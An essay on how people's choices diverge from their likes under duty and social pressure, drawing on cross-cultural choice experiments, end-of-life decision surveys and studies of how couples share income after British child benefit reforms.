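Miriam Willingal agreed to a marriage she did not want, and a judge had to decide from sworn statements how much weight to give her agreement. Few people choose under that kind of pressure, but people can choose things they do not especially like even when nobody threatens them. Psychologists have tried to measure how often this happens, mostly by offering people pens, pictures of shoes and puzzles.

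It helps to keep liking, choosing and owing apart. Liking is how much an option attracts a person, choosing is taking it, and owing is what she believes she must do for somebody else. Suppose a woman can spend Sunday at the beach or at her mother's. She scores the beach 5 for liking and her mother's house 3. She also feels that she owes her mother a visit, which scores 4 for owing, and she owes nobody a trip to the beach. Say that she picks the option with the highest value of

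liking + *w* × owing,

where *w* is the weight she gives to duty. If *w* is 1, her mother's house wins by 7 to 5. If *w* is a quarter, the beach wins by 5 to 4. An observer who knows only that she went to her mother's can't tell whether she enjoys the visits or feels obliged to make them. An economist may not mind, because a preference ranking can cover both. But anyone who wants to know what she would enjoy needs a second measurement, separate from the choice.

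### Pens and umbrellas

Savani, Markus and Conner (2008), in *Let Your Preference Be Your Guide*, took that second measurement with students in Mumbai and northern California. They first checked whether the Indians had vaguer preferences. Ninety Indians and 88 Americans rated pictures of 72 goods, such as chairs, watches and umbrellas, twice on a four-point scale. Both groups took about 1.7 seconds per picture. The Indians gave the same rating both times for 60 per cent of the items and the Americans for 63 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. This does not test Marriott's theory that food and company change a person, because the participants did not eat between the two rounds. When similar groups had to pick one picture out of four, however, the Indians took about half a second longer than the Americans.

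In the main experiment, thirty students from each country rated 64 items and then chose one item from each of sixteen sets of four. The Americans chose the item they had rated highest in 73 per cent of the sets and the Indians in 63 per cent. The difference was 0.9 standard deviations, which psychologists consider large.

The percentages are hard to interpret, though, because a four-point scale produces many ties. A student who gives all four shirts a 3 picks a top-rated shirt whichever one he takes. Indian students tended to spread their ratings more widely, so they may have had fewer ties and fewer chances to match by accident. Savani and colleagues also calculated the average rank of the chosen item, giving tied items the average of their places. Ties pull this average towards the middle rank of 2.5, which should have made the Americans look worse. The Americans still chose higher-ranked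 items, averaging 2.19 against the Indians' 2.36, so ties probably don't explain the gap.

In the next experiment, 49 Americans and 60 Indians rated five real black gel pens on six questions and then kept one. Of the Americans, 84 per cent kept the pen they had rated highest, compared with 62 per cent of the Indians. With samples this small, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere between about 6 and 38 percentage points. The Indians might also have passed up their favourite out of modesty, thinking it too generous a reward for ten minutes' work. Savani and colleagues tested this on another 102 Indian students and found that the price a student guessed for a pen made no difference to whether the student took it. Of these students, 67 per cent took their favourite.

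So most of the Indian students chose what they liked best. Their choices were still good evidence of what they liked, though not as good as the Americans' choices.

The two groups differed more sharply when someone else chose. In one experiment, the experimenter let some students pick a pen, then took it back with an apology and handed them another. The Americans liked the replacement pens much less than other Americans liked the same pens when they had picked them freely. The Indians liked the pens equally whether or not they had chosen them. Because of a clerical error, the Americans rated their pens on a seven-point scale and the Indians on a four-point one, which complicates the comparison. But another experiment, in which the experimenter chose a pen for some of the students, used the same scale for both groups and gave the same result.

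Duty does not obviously explain the Indians' other choices, since a student in Mumbai choosing a gel pen has no apparent obligation to anyone. Savani and colleagues mention practicality as one alternative, citing unpublished work in which it predicted Indians' choices better than Americans'. A student who likes the look of one pen but takes another because it will last longer has still followed his preferences in the economist's sense. The experiments show a looser link between liking and choosing among these Indians, but not that they chose against their own rankings.

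The same caution applies to marriage. Savani and colleagues cite a 1995 survey in which about half the Indians and 5 per cent of the Americans said they would marry someone who met all their requirements but whom they did not love. Savani and colleagues suggest that Indians may be even readier to disregard their preferences in such important matters. Perhaps so, but a woman who says yes may be acting on her own preference for a kind husband whom her parents trust over one she is in love with.

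### Who is watching?

Savani and Markus repeatedly tested whether involving other people changes Indians' choices, as it should if Indians take others' expectations into account. They had Indian students choose with a friend beside them, for a friend, or while a friend monitored them. None of these conditions made a detectable difference to how closely choices followed ratings.

A later set of experiments, by Savani, Wadhwa and colleagues (2015), had more success. *When Norms Loom Larger Than the Self* first asked 98 Americans and 90 Indians how people in their society would regard Rita, a young professional. Some participants read that Rita chose clothes, food and music only by what she liked. Others read that she also considered what was practical and what people would think. Americans and Indians alike expected people to approve less of Rita when she considered only her own taste, and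 by about the same amount. The difference was small (5.5 versus 6.0 on a seven-point scale), and participants evidently expected her to be fairly popular either way. Still, the result counts against the idea that Americans admire a person who consults only her own taste and Indians do not.

Savani and colleagues proposed that the two societies have similar norms but that Indians are more motivated to follow them. They had students at Stanford and in Bangalore repeat the rating and choosing tasks. For some students, small drawings of smiling and frowning eyes appeared on the screen during the choices.

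| | Americans who chose a top-rated item | Indians who chose a top-rated item |
|---|---|---|
| No eyes | 83% | 75% |
| Eyes | 87% | 68% |

The gap between the nationalities was clear with the drawings of eyes but not statistically significant without them. This result would be weak evidence on its own, because the drop among the Indians, from 75 to 68 per cent, was only just statistically significant, and it is odd that the drawings had an effect when a real friend looking on had not.

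Two larger online experiments support the proposal better. In the first, 506 participants rated shoes and then typed out a paragraph saying either that their compatriots respected people who followed their own preferences, or the reverse. The Americans chose a top-rated pair about 7.5 times out of ten whichever paragraph they had typed. The Indians did so 7.1 times after the first paragraph and 6.5 times after the second. In the other experiment, 775 people were told that their values were either very similar to or very different from those of the average person in their country. Earlier research suggested that people who feel unusual then try harder to fit in. Again only the Indians were affected, making 7.2 top-rated choices out of ten when they thought they were typical and 6.5 when they thought they were unusual.

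The gap between Indians and Americans was in the same direction in all these experiments, so it is probably real for students and online workers choosing consumer goods. Its size is much less certain, since it was 22 percentage points for the pens but about 4 among online participants who had just read that their society approved of following one's preferences. Savani led both sets of studies, so a replication by an unconnected group would add more than another experiment of the same kind. Neither set provides much evidence about how people choose a job or a spouse.

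Attitudes to choice also differ by class within the United States. Stephens, Fryberg and Markus (2011), in *When choice does not equal freedom*, found that working-class Americans associated choice less with freedom and more with difficulty than middle-class Americans did. Working-class observers who watched another person get a shirt preferred a shirt she had accepted from someone else to one she had picked herself. Savani and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which working-class white Americans liked a pen no better when they had chosen it themselves. *Social Class Differences in Consumer Choices* (2016) also reports that working-class people are more sensitive to others' choices. According to Markus and Schwartz, almost all the research on choice had used university-educated people. So the close link between choosing something and liking it may be typical of comfortable, educated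 Americans rather than Americans in general.

### Puzzles chosen by a mother

Summing liking and owing treats them as separate amounts, but who makes a choice can also change how much somebody enjoys the result.

*Rethinking the Value of Choice* (Iyengar and Lepper, 1999) reports two studies comparing how children in the United States responded to making their own choices and to having others choose for them. Ethan Zuckerman, in his notes on a talk by Iyengar, describes one in San Francisco's Japantown, where children solved anagrams with coloured markers. Some picked their own anagrams and markers, an experimenter picked for others, and mothers picked for the rest. The Anglo-American children did best when they chose for themselves. Across the two studies, they were less motivated when anyone else chose, whether an adult or another child. The Asian American children were most motivated when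 a trusted authority figure or peer chose for them.

The Asian American children's trust in their mothers matters to the interpretation, because if they had simply been obedient, an unfamiliar experimenter's choice might have worked as well. A child may work harder on a puzzle her mother chose because she thinks her mother knows what suits her, because she wants to please her, or because the puzzle has become something they share. In the first case, the mother's choice is good evidence of what the child likes. In the other two, the child likes the puzzle partly because her mother chose it, and she might lose interest if she learned that someone else had. Hernandez and Iyengar, in *What Drives Whom*, later proposed that people in cultures that stress interdependence act more as members of a collective, but the children's motivation alone doesn't show which explanation is right. The experiment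 also involved only small tasks, and a girl who enjoys anagrams her mother chose may still want to choose her own husband.

Miller, Das and Chakravarthy (2011) studied a related question in adults, whether a duty can feel like a free choice. In *Culture and the Role of Choice in Agency*, they asked Americans and Indians about helping friends and relatives when others strongly expected it and when they did not. Americans, but not Indians, associated strong expectations with less choice and less satisfaction. *A Cultural Psychology of Agency*, a later overview of this research, likewise reports that Americans associate more satisfaction with acting autonomously than with meeting social expectations, while Indians associate a good deal of satisfaction with both.

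People who grow up hearing duty praised may say they do it gladly for that reason, and the same doubt applies to the self-reports of Americans who grow up hearing freedom praised. In an earlier study by Miller and Bersoff, Indians felt as responsible for helping someone they disliked as someone they liked, whereas Americans felt more responsible for those they liked. On that evidence, an observer who sees a woman in Mumbai visit an unpleasant uncle can infer very little about her affection for him, and it would be rash to conclude that somebody forced her to go.

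### What the doctor should say

Much more is at stake when a patient is dying, and relatives often make choices for the patient. Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues (1995), in *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy*, surveyed 800 people aged 65 and over at senior centres in Los Angeles County, 200 from each of four ethnic groups. Interviewers described a patient whose cancer had spread and could not be cured, then asked whether the doctor should tell the patient about the cancer and whether the doctor should say it would probably be fatal. They also asked who should decide whether to use machines that would briefly prolong the patient's life, perhaps uncomfortably.

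| | Tell the patient of the cancer | Tell the patient he or she will probably die | Patient should decide about machines | Family should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European American | 87% | 69% | 65% | 21% |
| African American | 89% | 63% | 60% | 26% |
| Mexican American | 65% | 48% | 41% | 46% |
| Korean American | 47% | 35% | 28% | 57% |

The last column comes from *A Discourse of Relationships in Bioethics* (Frank, Blackhall and colleagues, 1998), which followed up the survey with interviews. At least 90 per cent of every group thought the doctor should tell the family, so the disagreement was over whether the patient should know as well.

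Ethnicity predicted the answers better than education, income or age, and the differences between the groups were large and very unlikely to be due to chance. But a doctor who assumed that every elderly Korean American wanted the family to decide would have been wrong about 43 per cent of those in the sample, and one who assumed that every European American wanted the patient to decide would have been wrong about 35 per cent. Among the European Americans, Jewish respondents were less likely than the others to favour telling a patient that death was near (52 against 75 per cent). All the Korean Americans chose to be interviewed in Korean, although about two-thirds of them had lived in the United States for more than ten years. Because the interviews are now thirty years old, the percentages are a poor guide to what their grandchildren think.

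Some people also thought that the patient should know about the cancer but that somebody else should make the decisions. Among Korean Americans, 47 per cent would tell the patient about the cancer but only 28 per cent would let the patient decide about the machines, so at least 19 per cent must have held this view. At least 22 per cent of European Americans must have held it too. Mexican Americans who used more English and mixed more with "Anglos" were more likely to favour telling the patient (83 against 60 per cent), but no more likely to want the patient to decide.

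### Mrs Kim's contradiction

Korean Americans in the survey strongly favoured life-sustaining machines in general but strongly opposed them for themselves. Frank and colleagues tried to explain this by interviewing twenty of these respondents at length. They describe one they call Mrs Kim, a 79-year-old Buddhist who had come from Seoul twelve years earlier.

Mrs Kim once had an operation without knowing it was for cancer. Her children told her two years later. She said she would have been a fool not to be curious, but that her children had done a good thing for her, since a patient who knows she has cancer can't stop thinking about death. When the interviewer asked about machines, she said she would rather die sooner if a longer life meant pain. For a child, a husband or a parent, though, she would ask for the treatment, to see them "even one more day". Her own children might want the same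 for her. "I am the one who is going to die," she said, "so I don't control the situation." The interviewer asked whether this was contradictory. She agreed that it was, but said it was the right thing to do.

One can describe her position consistently as two rankings. She ranks a quick death above a painful delay, and she ranks her children above herself as the people who should decide. The rankings conflict only if her children choose the machines, and then she thinks their duty to try everything outweighs what she would like. A doctor who asked only about the machines would record that she refused them, while a doctor who asked only who should decide would record her children's names. Both records would be accurate, but they could lead to opposite treatments.

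A proxy usually tries to choose as the patient would have chosen. Mrs Kim instead expects her children to do what good children do, which includes keeping a parent alive. If they privately agreed with her about the machines, they might still feel unable to say so, and she could be kept on machines that neither she nor they wanted.

### Asking who should decide

Blackhall and colleagues advised doctors to ask patients whether they want to receive information and make decisions themselves or leave both to their families. The Los Angeles Times (1995), reporting on the survey, presented this as a way to avoid assuming what a patient wants. Patients of any ethnic group could then choose for themselves whether to make the decision or hand it to their families.

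This is much better than guessing from a surname, but the suggested question combines information and decisions, which people in the survey treated separately. A patient who wants to know everything but leave the decisions to others can't answer it well. Doctors could easily fix that by asking about each separately. They could also ask before the test results arrive, because "Shall I tell you or your son?" would itself alarm someone waiting to hear about a tumour.

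Pressure is a harder problem, because it can affect a patient's answer about who should decide as well as the decision itself. Suppose a widow lives in her son's house and he interprets for her at the hospital. When the doctor asks who should decide, she says her son should. She may trust him completely, or she may be afraid of losing her home if she insults him in front of the doctor, and her words would be the same in either case. Asking first therefore does not remove the difficulty that the judge faced with Miriam's yes.

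The doctor can at least see her alone, with an interpreter from outside the family, and ask again later so that she can change her mind. It would also help to ask what she would want if her son were content with any answer. The aim is to separate what she would like from what she feels she owes, and Mrs Kim gave a clear answer when her interviewer asked something similar. But people cannot always set aside their obligations when they imagine such a situation, and a patient who wants to spare her son guilt may regard that as her own wish rather than as pressure.

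Her reply would not settle which wish to follow either. If she says she would refuse the machines but wants her son to decide anyway, a doctor who follows her refusal instead of letting him decide takes away a decision she deliberately gave him. There is a good case for letting him decide if she made that choice without fear and can take it back. There is also a good case for asking her whether the doctor may tell him what she said about the machines, since he might be relieved to hear it.

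American law lets patients put the delegation in writing beforehand, using forms that name someone to decide or set out which treatments to refuse. In the survey, 28 per cent of European Americans had completed such a form, but none of the 200 Korean Americans had, including the twenty who knew about them. The Korean Americans were the most likely to say that such planning was unnecessary because the family would know what to do.

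### Describing a neighbour and being oneself

Some scholars attribute all these differences to different ideas of what a person is. Richard Shweder and Edmund Bourne gave an influential version of this argument in *Does the Concept of the Person Vary Cross-Culturally?* (1984). They asked people in Chicago and in Orissa, in eastern India, to describe someone they knew well, then classified the phrases. The Americans more often named traits that would apply anywhere, such as being friendly. The Oriyas more often described what the person did and for whom, such as bringing cakes to the family on festival days. Shweder and Bourne concluded that the Oriyas had a "sociocentric" idea of the person, as part of a larger social whole, whereas the Americans had an "egocentric" one. They rejected lack of schooling and inability to think abstractly as explanations.

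The descriptions are good evidence of how people talk about their neighbours, but weaker evidence of how they experience themselves. In 1993 the anthropologist Melford Spiro objected that scholars were confusing a culture's official concept of the person with the self that people experience. He had done fieldwork among Buddhist villagers in Burma. According to Buddhist doctrine, no one has an enduring self, but the villagers he knew believed in one, partly because they felt that they had one.

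The experiments with pens and umbrellas partly support Spiro. Savani and colleagues quote an ancient Indian text that describes freedom as a mind without likes and dislikes, yet the students in Mumbai rated umbrellas as quickly and almost as consistently as the Californians did. But official ideas did affect choices, which changed when Indians read that their society disapproved of people who followed only their own tastes. An idea about how a good person behaves can change what someone picks without changing what she likes, which matters to anyone who uses choices as training data.

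Shweder and Bourne's contrast also combines several differences into a single scale. Vignoles and colleagues (2016), in *Beyond the "East–West" Dichotomy*, surveyed 2,924 students in sixteen countries and then 7,279 adults from 55 cultural groups in 33 countries. They found seven separate ways in which people describe themselves as more independent or more interdependent. These include whether they make their own decisions or are open to others' influence, whether they put their own interests or other people's first, and whether they rely on themselves or on others. A group could be independent in one way and interdependent in another. The pattern did not fit a simple division between East and West, and it varied with religious heritage and economic development as well as with how individualistic the culture was.

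These are self-descriptions, so Spiro's objection partly applies to them too, but they are still the broadest evidence of the three on selfhood. They are also more useful than LiPuma's claim that everybody is part individual and part dividual, because they separate the parts. Making one's own decisions and putting one's own interests first are separate dimensions, so a person's position on one does not determine her position on the other. A woman may insist on deciding about her own treatment and then choose whatever is easiest for her children, while another may leave everything to her son and expect him to think only of her comfort. Mrs Kim left the decision to her children and expected them to base it on how much they wanted to see her for one more day.

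## Child benefit in Britain: does a couple choose as one?

Until the late 1970s, the British state gave much of its support for children as a deduction from income tax, which typically went to the father. The government then replaced the deduction with child benefit, a cash payment to the mother. A couple's total income could stay much the same, but more of it was now paid to the mother. If husband and wife choose as one, this should make no difference to what they buy. Economists had habitually treated a household as one person with one set of preferences, and they used the reform to test that assumption.

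### One ranking for two people

For most of the twentieth century, economists modelled each household as having a single utility function and a single budget, according to *Gender inequality in expenditure* (Blundell, Karjalainen and colleagues, 2025). Paul Samuelson and Gary Becker offered different justifications for this unitary household model.

In 1956, Samuelson assumed that family members agree on how much each of them should have and divide their goods accordingly. Their agreed ranking then works like one person's. But he did not explain how they reach this agreement, and the family that voted in a cycle over the grandmother's future shows that they may fail to reach one.

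Becker assumed that the head of the family cares about the others. Suppose a husband earns 80, his wife earns 20, and he wants her to have 40 of their combined 100, so he gives her 20. If the government moves 5 from his income to hers, he has 75 and she has 25, so he gives her only 15 and she ends up with 40 again. He can offset the change fully only if he was already giving her at least 5. If he had been giving her 3, he could cut that to nothing and she would still be 2 better off.

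Both versions predict that what a couple buys depends on their total income, whoever receives it. This is known as income pooling, and it has little to do with bank accounts. The Women's Budget Group's *Distribution of Money* (2021) cites a 2010 European study suggesting that about 30 per cent of couples did not fully pool their income, but spouses with separate accounts could still spend exactly as they would from a joint one. A joint account gives both spouses access to the money, but it does not ensure that they have an equal say in how to spend it.

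Samuelson's couple decide together, while Becker's follow the husband's ranking, which Becker thought would prevail even if the husband could not give orders. A couple that passed the pooling test might therefore agree perfectly, or the wife's wishes might count only as far as her husband cared about them.

### What each could get without the other

In the early 1980s, two pairs of economists, Marilyn Manser and Murray Brown, and Marjorie McElroy and Mary Jean Horney, gave husband and wife separate utility functions and treated marriage as a bargain. They drew on John Nash's theory of bargaining from around 1950. Each spouse has a fallback, the utility he or she would get if they failed to agree, and in these models failing to agree usually means divorce. Nash's solution is the division that maximises

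(*u*(A) − *d*(A)) × (*u*(B) − *d*(B)),

where *u* is what a spouse gets from the agreement and *d* is that spouse's fallback. Say that utility is just money, that the couple have 100 together, and that apart A would have 20 and B would have 40. Staying together gains them 40, which they split equally, so A gets 40 and B gets 60. If A's fallback rises to 25 and B's falls to 35, A gets 45 and B gets 55, although they still have 100 between them.

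Child benefit may not have changed either spouse's fallback. A mother who kept the children after a divorce would probably have received the benefit anyway, so the reform mainly changed who received it while the couple were together. In 1993 Shelly Lundberg and Robert Pollak proposed a "separate spheres" model in which the fallback is an uncooperative marriage. The spouses stay together but stop coordinating, and each provides whatever custom assigns to his or her sex. She might buy the children's clothes while he pays the rent. Paying child benefit to her makes her better off in such a marriage, which strengthens her bargaining position even if neither spouse would ever leave.

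A couple may appear to pool their income even if they don't cooperate. If a husband gives his wife housekeeping money and she starts to receive child benefit, he may cut the housekeeping money by the same amount. Their spending would then stay the same, although they had agreed on nothing.

### A bargaining weight

Pierre-André Chiappori proposed in 1988 to leave the details of bargaining aside. His collective household model assumes only that spouses have their own utility functions and reach an efficient choice, meaning that no other affordable choice would make one of them better off without making the other worse off. Economists usually write this as choosing the option that maximises

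*m*·*u*(A) + (1 − *m*)·*u*(B).

The number *m*, between 0 and 1, is A's bargaining weight. It can depend on who controls which income, divorce law, and how well each spouse could do elsewhere.

Suppose the couple have 100 to spend, A cares only about her own goods and B only about his, and their utilities are the logarithms of what they get. If A's goods cost *a*, the couple maximise

*m* log *a* + (1 − *m*) log(100 − *a*).

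At the best division, moving one more pound from B to A adds as much weighted utility as it removes, so *m*/*a* = (1 − *m*)/(100 − *a*), which gives *a* = 100*m*. If moving a benefit to A raises *m* from 0.40 to 0.45, spending on her goods rises from £40 to £45 and spending on his falls from £60 to £55. In a unitary household *m* is fixed, so moving the benefit doesn't change spending on either person's goods.

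The model does not require selfish spouses, since A's utility can depend on what her children or her husband get. Suppose A cares equally about her own goods and the children's, while B puts three-quarters of the weight on his own goods and a quarter on the children's. With log utilities, the couple would then spend:

| | *m* = 0.40 | *m* = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| A's goods | 20.00 | 22.50 |
| B's goods | 45.00 | 41.25 |
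| Children's goods | 35.00 | 36.25 |

The children gain only 1.25 because both parents were already buying things for them. The children have no bargaining weight of their own in this example, so their welfare counts only as far as a parent cares about it.

### Clothes before and after the switch

The pooling prediction can't be tested simply by comparing couples in which the wife earns a lot with couples in which she earns little. The two groups may have different tastes, and a woman with a full-time job may need different clothes. *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?* (Lundberg, Pollak and Wales, 1997) used the child benefit reform because Parliament, not the couples, had changed who received the money.

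Lundberg and colleagues used data from Britain's Family Expenditure Survey. Household spending surveys seldom show who consumed what, since anyone in the household could have eaten a loaf of bread. Clothing is an exception, because the survey recorded men's, women's and children's clothes separately. Spending on both women's and children's clothes rose relative to spending on men's at about the time of the switch, as the table above shows. The researchers took this as strong evidence against pooling.

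They had no comparison group, though, because every family with children was eligible for child benefit. Anything else that made women spend more on clothes in those years could have produced part of the result. Hotchkiss (2005) repeated the analysis and added couples without children, whom the reform did not affect. Their spending on women's clothes also rose relative to men's.

In an invented example, the ratio of spending on women's to men's clothing rises from 1.5 to 1.8 among parents and from 1.6 to 1.9 among childless couples. The parents' figures alone would suggest that the reform raised the ratio by 0.3, but because the ratio rose equally among childless couples, the reform may have had no effect. In Hotchkiss's data, the difference between the two groups' changes was not statistically significant. She tried several explanations and found that none could rule out either pooling or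 bargaining, so she did not conclude that couples pool their income.

In *Out of the Wallet and into the Purse* (2008), Jennifer Ward-Batts used records of individual households and a much wider range of goods. After the reform, the share of spending on toys, children's pocket money and meals from restaurants and takeaways rose, while the share spent on cigars, pipe tobacco and snuff, which she counted as men's tobacco, fell. She did not find similar shifts among married couples without children. In her doctoral thesis, *Essays on intrahousehold allocation*, she reported that the reform affected how much spouses worked in ways the unitary model does not predict.

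These results seem more convincing than the ratio of spending on women's clothes to spending on men's. A general change in women's fashion or employment might explain why wives bought more dresses, but it would hardly explain why fathers, and not childless husbands, bought less pipe tobacco. Hotchkiss's objection still weakens the evidence from the clothing ratio, which is the best-known finding.

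Another possible explanation is the payment's name. The reform replaced a line in a tax calculation with a payment called child benefit, and a couple who chose as one might feel that money with that name should go to the children. But this would not explain a rise in spending on women's clothes. *Who benefits from child benefit?* also found that British families spent child benefit disproportionately on goods for adults, compared with how they spent other income, which is some evidence against this explanation. One possible reason for that pattern is that parents protect spending on their children when money is short, so an extra pound makes more difference to the adults.

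### A second switch, in 2003

Britain moved money from husbands to wives again a generation later. The Working Families' Tax Credit, which topped up the incomes of low-paid parents, usually came with the wages of the partner who had a job. In November 2002 the average award was about £81 a week, while the main earner in the couples who received it earned about £201 a week before tax. In April 2003 the government replaced it with two credits and paid the one for children to the parent the couple named as the main carer.

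Fisher (2014), in *British Tax Credit Simplification, the Intra-household Distribution of Income and Family Consumption*, compared couples where the man's income was in the bottom quarter with couples where it was in the middle half. The reform should have affected the poorer couples much more. Using a preferred method, Fisher found no statistically significant change in eleven broad categories of spending, such as food, transport and clothing, as the unitary model predicts. But spending within those categories did change. The poorer couples cut their gambling by about a third relative to the others, and they spent more on toys, musical instruments and home improvements. Couples in the poorest fifth also spent less on holidays.

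Spending on women's clothes did not clearly change this time. Fisher suggests that clothes had become so cheap that couples had less reason to disagree about them. Clothes and shoes took about 12 per cent of household spending in the data Lundberg and colleagues used, but only 5 per cent in Fisher's.

Some of his results are fragile. He reports that spending on home improvements rose by 125 per cent, but the coefficient he gives (2.604 on a logarithmic scale) implies about 1,250 per cent. The poorer couples had been spending an average of only £1.31 a week on this, and spending in the comparison group varied enormously, so a few new kitchens could account for much of the result. He also tested about two dozen kinds of spending, and a few would probably have shown significant changes by chance.

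Maintenance payments also fell by more than half among the poorest couples, although this estimate is imprecise. Men make most of these payments, usually to support children who live with a former partner. If the fall was real, a reform that strengthened the mother's position in one household took money from children in another, and a study of how couples share their income would not include those children.

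### Choosing the recipient by lot

Governments in many countries now pay cash benefits to mothers, partly because they expect mothers to spend more of the money on children. A randomised trial can test that expectation more directly than a reform can, by paying the same amount to a man in some households and a woman in others.

For *The Effect of Gender-Targeted Transfers* (2020), Almås, Somville and Vandewalle studied households in seventeen villages in Chhattisgarh, in central India. In each household they randomly chose either the man or the woman who headed it, interviewed that person weekly for up to six months, and paid him or her 150 rupees after each interview (about $2, or half of what a household typically spent on food in a week). They attached no conditions and did not say what the money was for. The interviewers asked about 195 kinds of purchase, among other things.

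Households spent, saved and earned about the same whichever spouse received the money, and the food they bought was equally nutritious. But when women received it, households spent more on saris, hair oil, lotion and perfume, and the women had more say in household decisions. As in Fisher's study, the totals hardly changed but spending on some goods did, so the results don't fully support the unitary model either.

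The person who received the money also answered the questions, which could bias the answers. For example, a woman may remember buying a sari that her husband never knew about. Almås and colleagues adjusted for what each person had reported before the first payment, which should remove some of this bias. The adjustment would not remove the effect of men losing interest in the questions over time, and men missed more of the interviews.

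Trials in other countries have mostly failed to find that mothers spend more on children. Haushofer and Shapiro (2013) describe one in Kenya that paid either the husband or the wife $300 or $1,100, at once or in nine monthly instalments. It found no significant difference between paying husbands and paying wives, but Almås and colleagues note that it had too few households to rule out fairly large effects in either direction. In Morocco, payments for educational support greatly increased school attendance, and it made very little difference whether the father or the mother received them. Parents there knew what the money was for, which may have left them less to bargain over. In *Evidence from a randomized evaluation of the household welfare impacts*, Akresh, De Walque and Kazianga report on a two-year trial in Burkina Faso that varied both who was paid and whether the family had to meet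 conditions such as sending older children to school.

According to a review on the research blog GlobalDev, most of these trials found no difference in spending on children. The exception was North Macedonia, where families spent a somewhat larger share of their budget on food when the mother received the money. The poorer of these families also ate a more nutritious diet.

So the claim that mothers can be relied on to spend a benefit on children looks doubtful as a general rule, but the pooling test examines a different claim. If both parents care equally about their children, a change in bargaining weight will move money between the adults' own goods without changing the children's share. One would expect to see that shift in spending on goods such as saris and hair oil.

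### Inferring shares from clothes

Blundell and colleagues tried to estimate how British couples share all their spending, not only whether a particular reform changed it. Using the same series of surveys, from 1978 to 2019, they estimated the fraction of adult spending that went to women. Because couples share rent and food, the researchers again had to infer this fraction from spending on clothes.

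It would not be enough to check whether a couple spends more on her clothes than on his, since women may simply like clothes more. Blundell and colleagues looked instead at how fast the share of the budget that goes on clothes rises as the budget grows. Among single people it rises 1.8 times as fast for women as for men. If the same ratio holds in couples, they infer that the woman and the man have equal shares of the budget. Writing *s* for how fast a couple's spending share on the woman's clothes rises and *t* for the man's, the woman's share of adult spending is

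*s* / (*s* + 1.8*t*).

If the two rise equally fast, her share is 1/2.8, or about 36 per cent. If hers rises 2.2 times as fast as his, her share is 2.2/4, or 55 per cent.

By this measure, women's share rose by 12 or 13 percentage points over the four decades, to roughly half. In couples without children, nearly all the rise came before the mid-1990s. Mothers' share stayed flat until about 2008 and then rose, though the rise is not statistically significant. Inequality between individuals grew about two-thirds as much as inequality between households, because women were catching up with the men they lived with.

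The early rise among childless women fits Hotchkiss's finding that childless couples were also buying relatively more women's clothes. Something other than child benefit was apparently improving women's position, and Blundell and colleagues suggest better jobs, less stigma for single women and more control over having children. But the two findings are not independent, because both use clothing data from the same surveys. The new estimates also can't show what child benefit did for mothers, because the data begin when the switch was already under way.

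The method depends on strong assumptions. Marriage may change how much women care about clothes relative to men, but the method assumes that it does not change the 1.8. Blundell and colleagues also imposed a simplifying restriction that their data strongly rejected. Without it, their estimates were less precise but led to the same main conclusions. They also assumed that couples choose efficiently, which others have tested by comparing the farm plots of West African husbands and wives.

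### A question she could not understand

In all these models, each spouse has their own interests and knows what they are. The economist Amartya Sen questioned this in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (1987). He discussed the common observation that a typical woman in rural India, if asked about her personal welfare, would find the question unintelligible or answer by describing how her family was doing. Some scholars concluded that the idea of personal welfare does not apply there. Sen cites Veena Das and Ralph Nicholas as the most forceful of them.

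Sen accepted that such women exist but rejected the conclusion. He pointed out that their perceptions vary within India and can change, for instance when women take paid work or enter politics. He also argued that a woman who thinks only of her family's welfare helps keep her household unequal, because she will not object when others eat better than she does. In his view, the absence of protest is poor evidence that an arrangement is fair, because people often accept unfair ones as legitimate.

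These points explain how a deprived woman might come to see no deprivation, but they do not establish that she is deprived. Someone who believed that her welfare was her family's could accept both points. Sen's argument that she is deprived rests on the body. Malnutrition, disease and early death are bad for a person whether or not she has an opinion about them, and she can starve even if her society regards the family as the person. Sen measured well-being by what people are able to do and be, such as being well nourished, avoiding preventable illness and reading.

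He supported this with population figures. In the 1980s, India had about 93 women for every 100 men, while Africa had 102. With Africa's ratio and the same number of men, India would have had about 30 million more women. These figures can't show what happened in any one household, but they are hard to explain by saying that Indian women think of welfare differently.

Sen thought bargaining models improved on Samuelson and Becker because spouses have conflicting interests as well as reasons to cooperate. He wanted the models to also include what people believe their interests to be and what they believe each spouse contributes. A wife who attaches little value to her own well-being will come out of the bargain worse off. Families tend to credit whoever brings in money, even if someone else works longer hours, and to think the earner deserves more. Sen noted that the northern states of Punjab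 and Haryana, where few women earned money outside the home, had only 87 or 88 women for every 100 men, while southern states, where more women did, had between 96 and 103. North and south India differ in many other ways, so this is only suggestive.

The collective model can illustrate what he meant by perceived interests. Suppose husband and wife have equal bargaining weights, so that *m* is 0.5. The husband, as before, puts three-quarters of the weight on his own goods and a quarter on the children's, but the wife now puts only a tenth on her own goods and the rest on the children's. The couple will spend 37.50 on him, 57.50 on the children and 5 on her. She has as much influence as her husband and gets what she wants, but she may be badly fed. Raising her bargaining weight to 0.6 would increase spending on her only to 6.

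A bargaining weight therefore measures who decides, and it can mislead anyone who uses it to judge whose welfare the household serves. In this example, paying child benefit to the mother would help the children a great deal but barely benefit her. An economist who estimated her utility function perfectly would not notice a problem, because the function describes what she values.

Asking her would not reveal it either. She might sincerely say that she was well if her children were well, and a system that learned preferences from her answers or choices would learn to leave her out. Or she might say it only because a stranger had asked her in front of her mother-in-law. A private interview would help in that second case, as it would help the widow whose son interpreted for her at the hospital, but if the mother was sincere, she would say the same thing in private.

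Answers can mislead even about plain facts if they come from only some of the people affected. After the Bengal famine of 1943, a survey asked people who were receiving cooked food which of their relatives had died, and it found more deaths among men. Sen reports that fuller data did not support this. Relief officials were more reluctant to feed able-bodied men, so the people in the queues were disproportionately women. A woman with a husband, a son and a daughter has two close male relatives and one female, so a survey of such women would count more dead men even if the famine had killed both sexes equally.

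Jackson's *Cooperative conflicts and gender relations* (2013) analysed games that husbands and wives in eastern Uganda had played for money in 2005. She questioned Sen's emphasis on women's low perception of their own welfare and his view that cash contributions are the basis of bargaining power. Games played with a researcher's money differ from decisions about who eats first, and findings from Uganda may not apply to India. But the objection is a useful warning, because an outsider who hears a woman say she wants nothing can too easily decide that she doesn't understand her own life.

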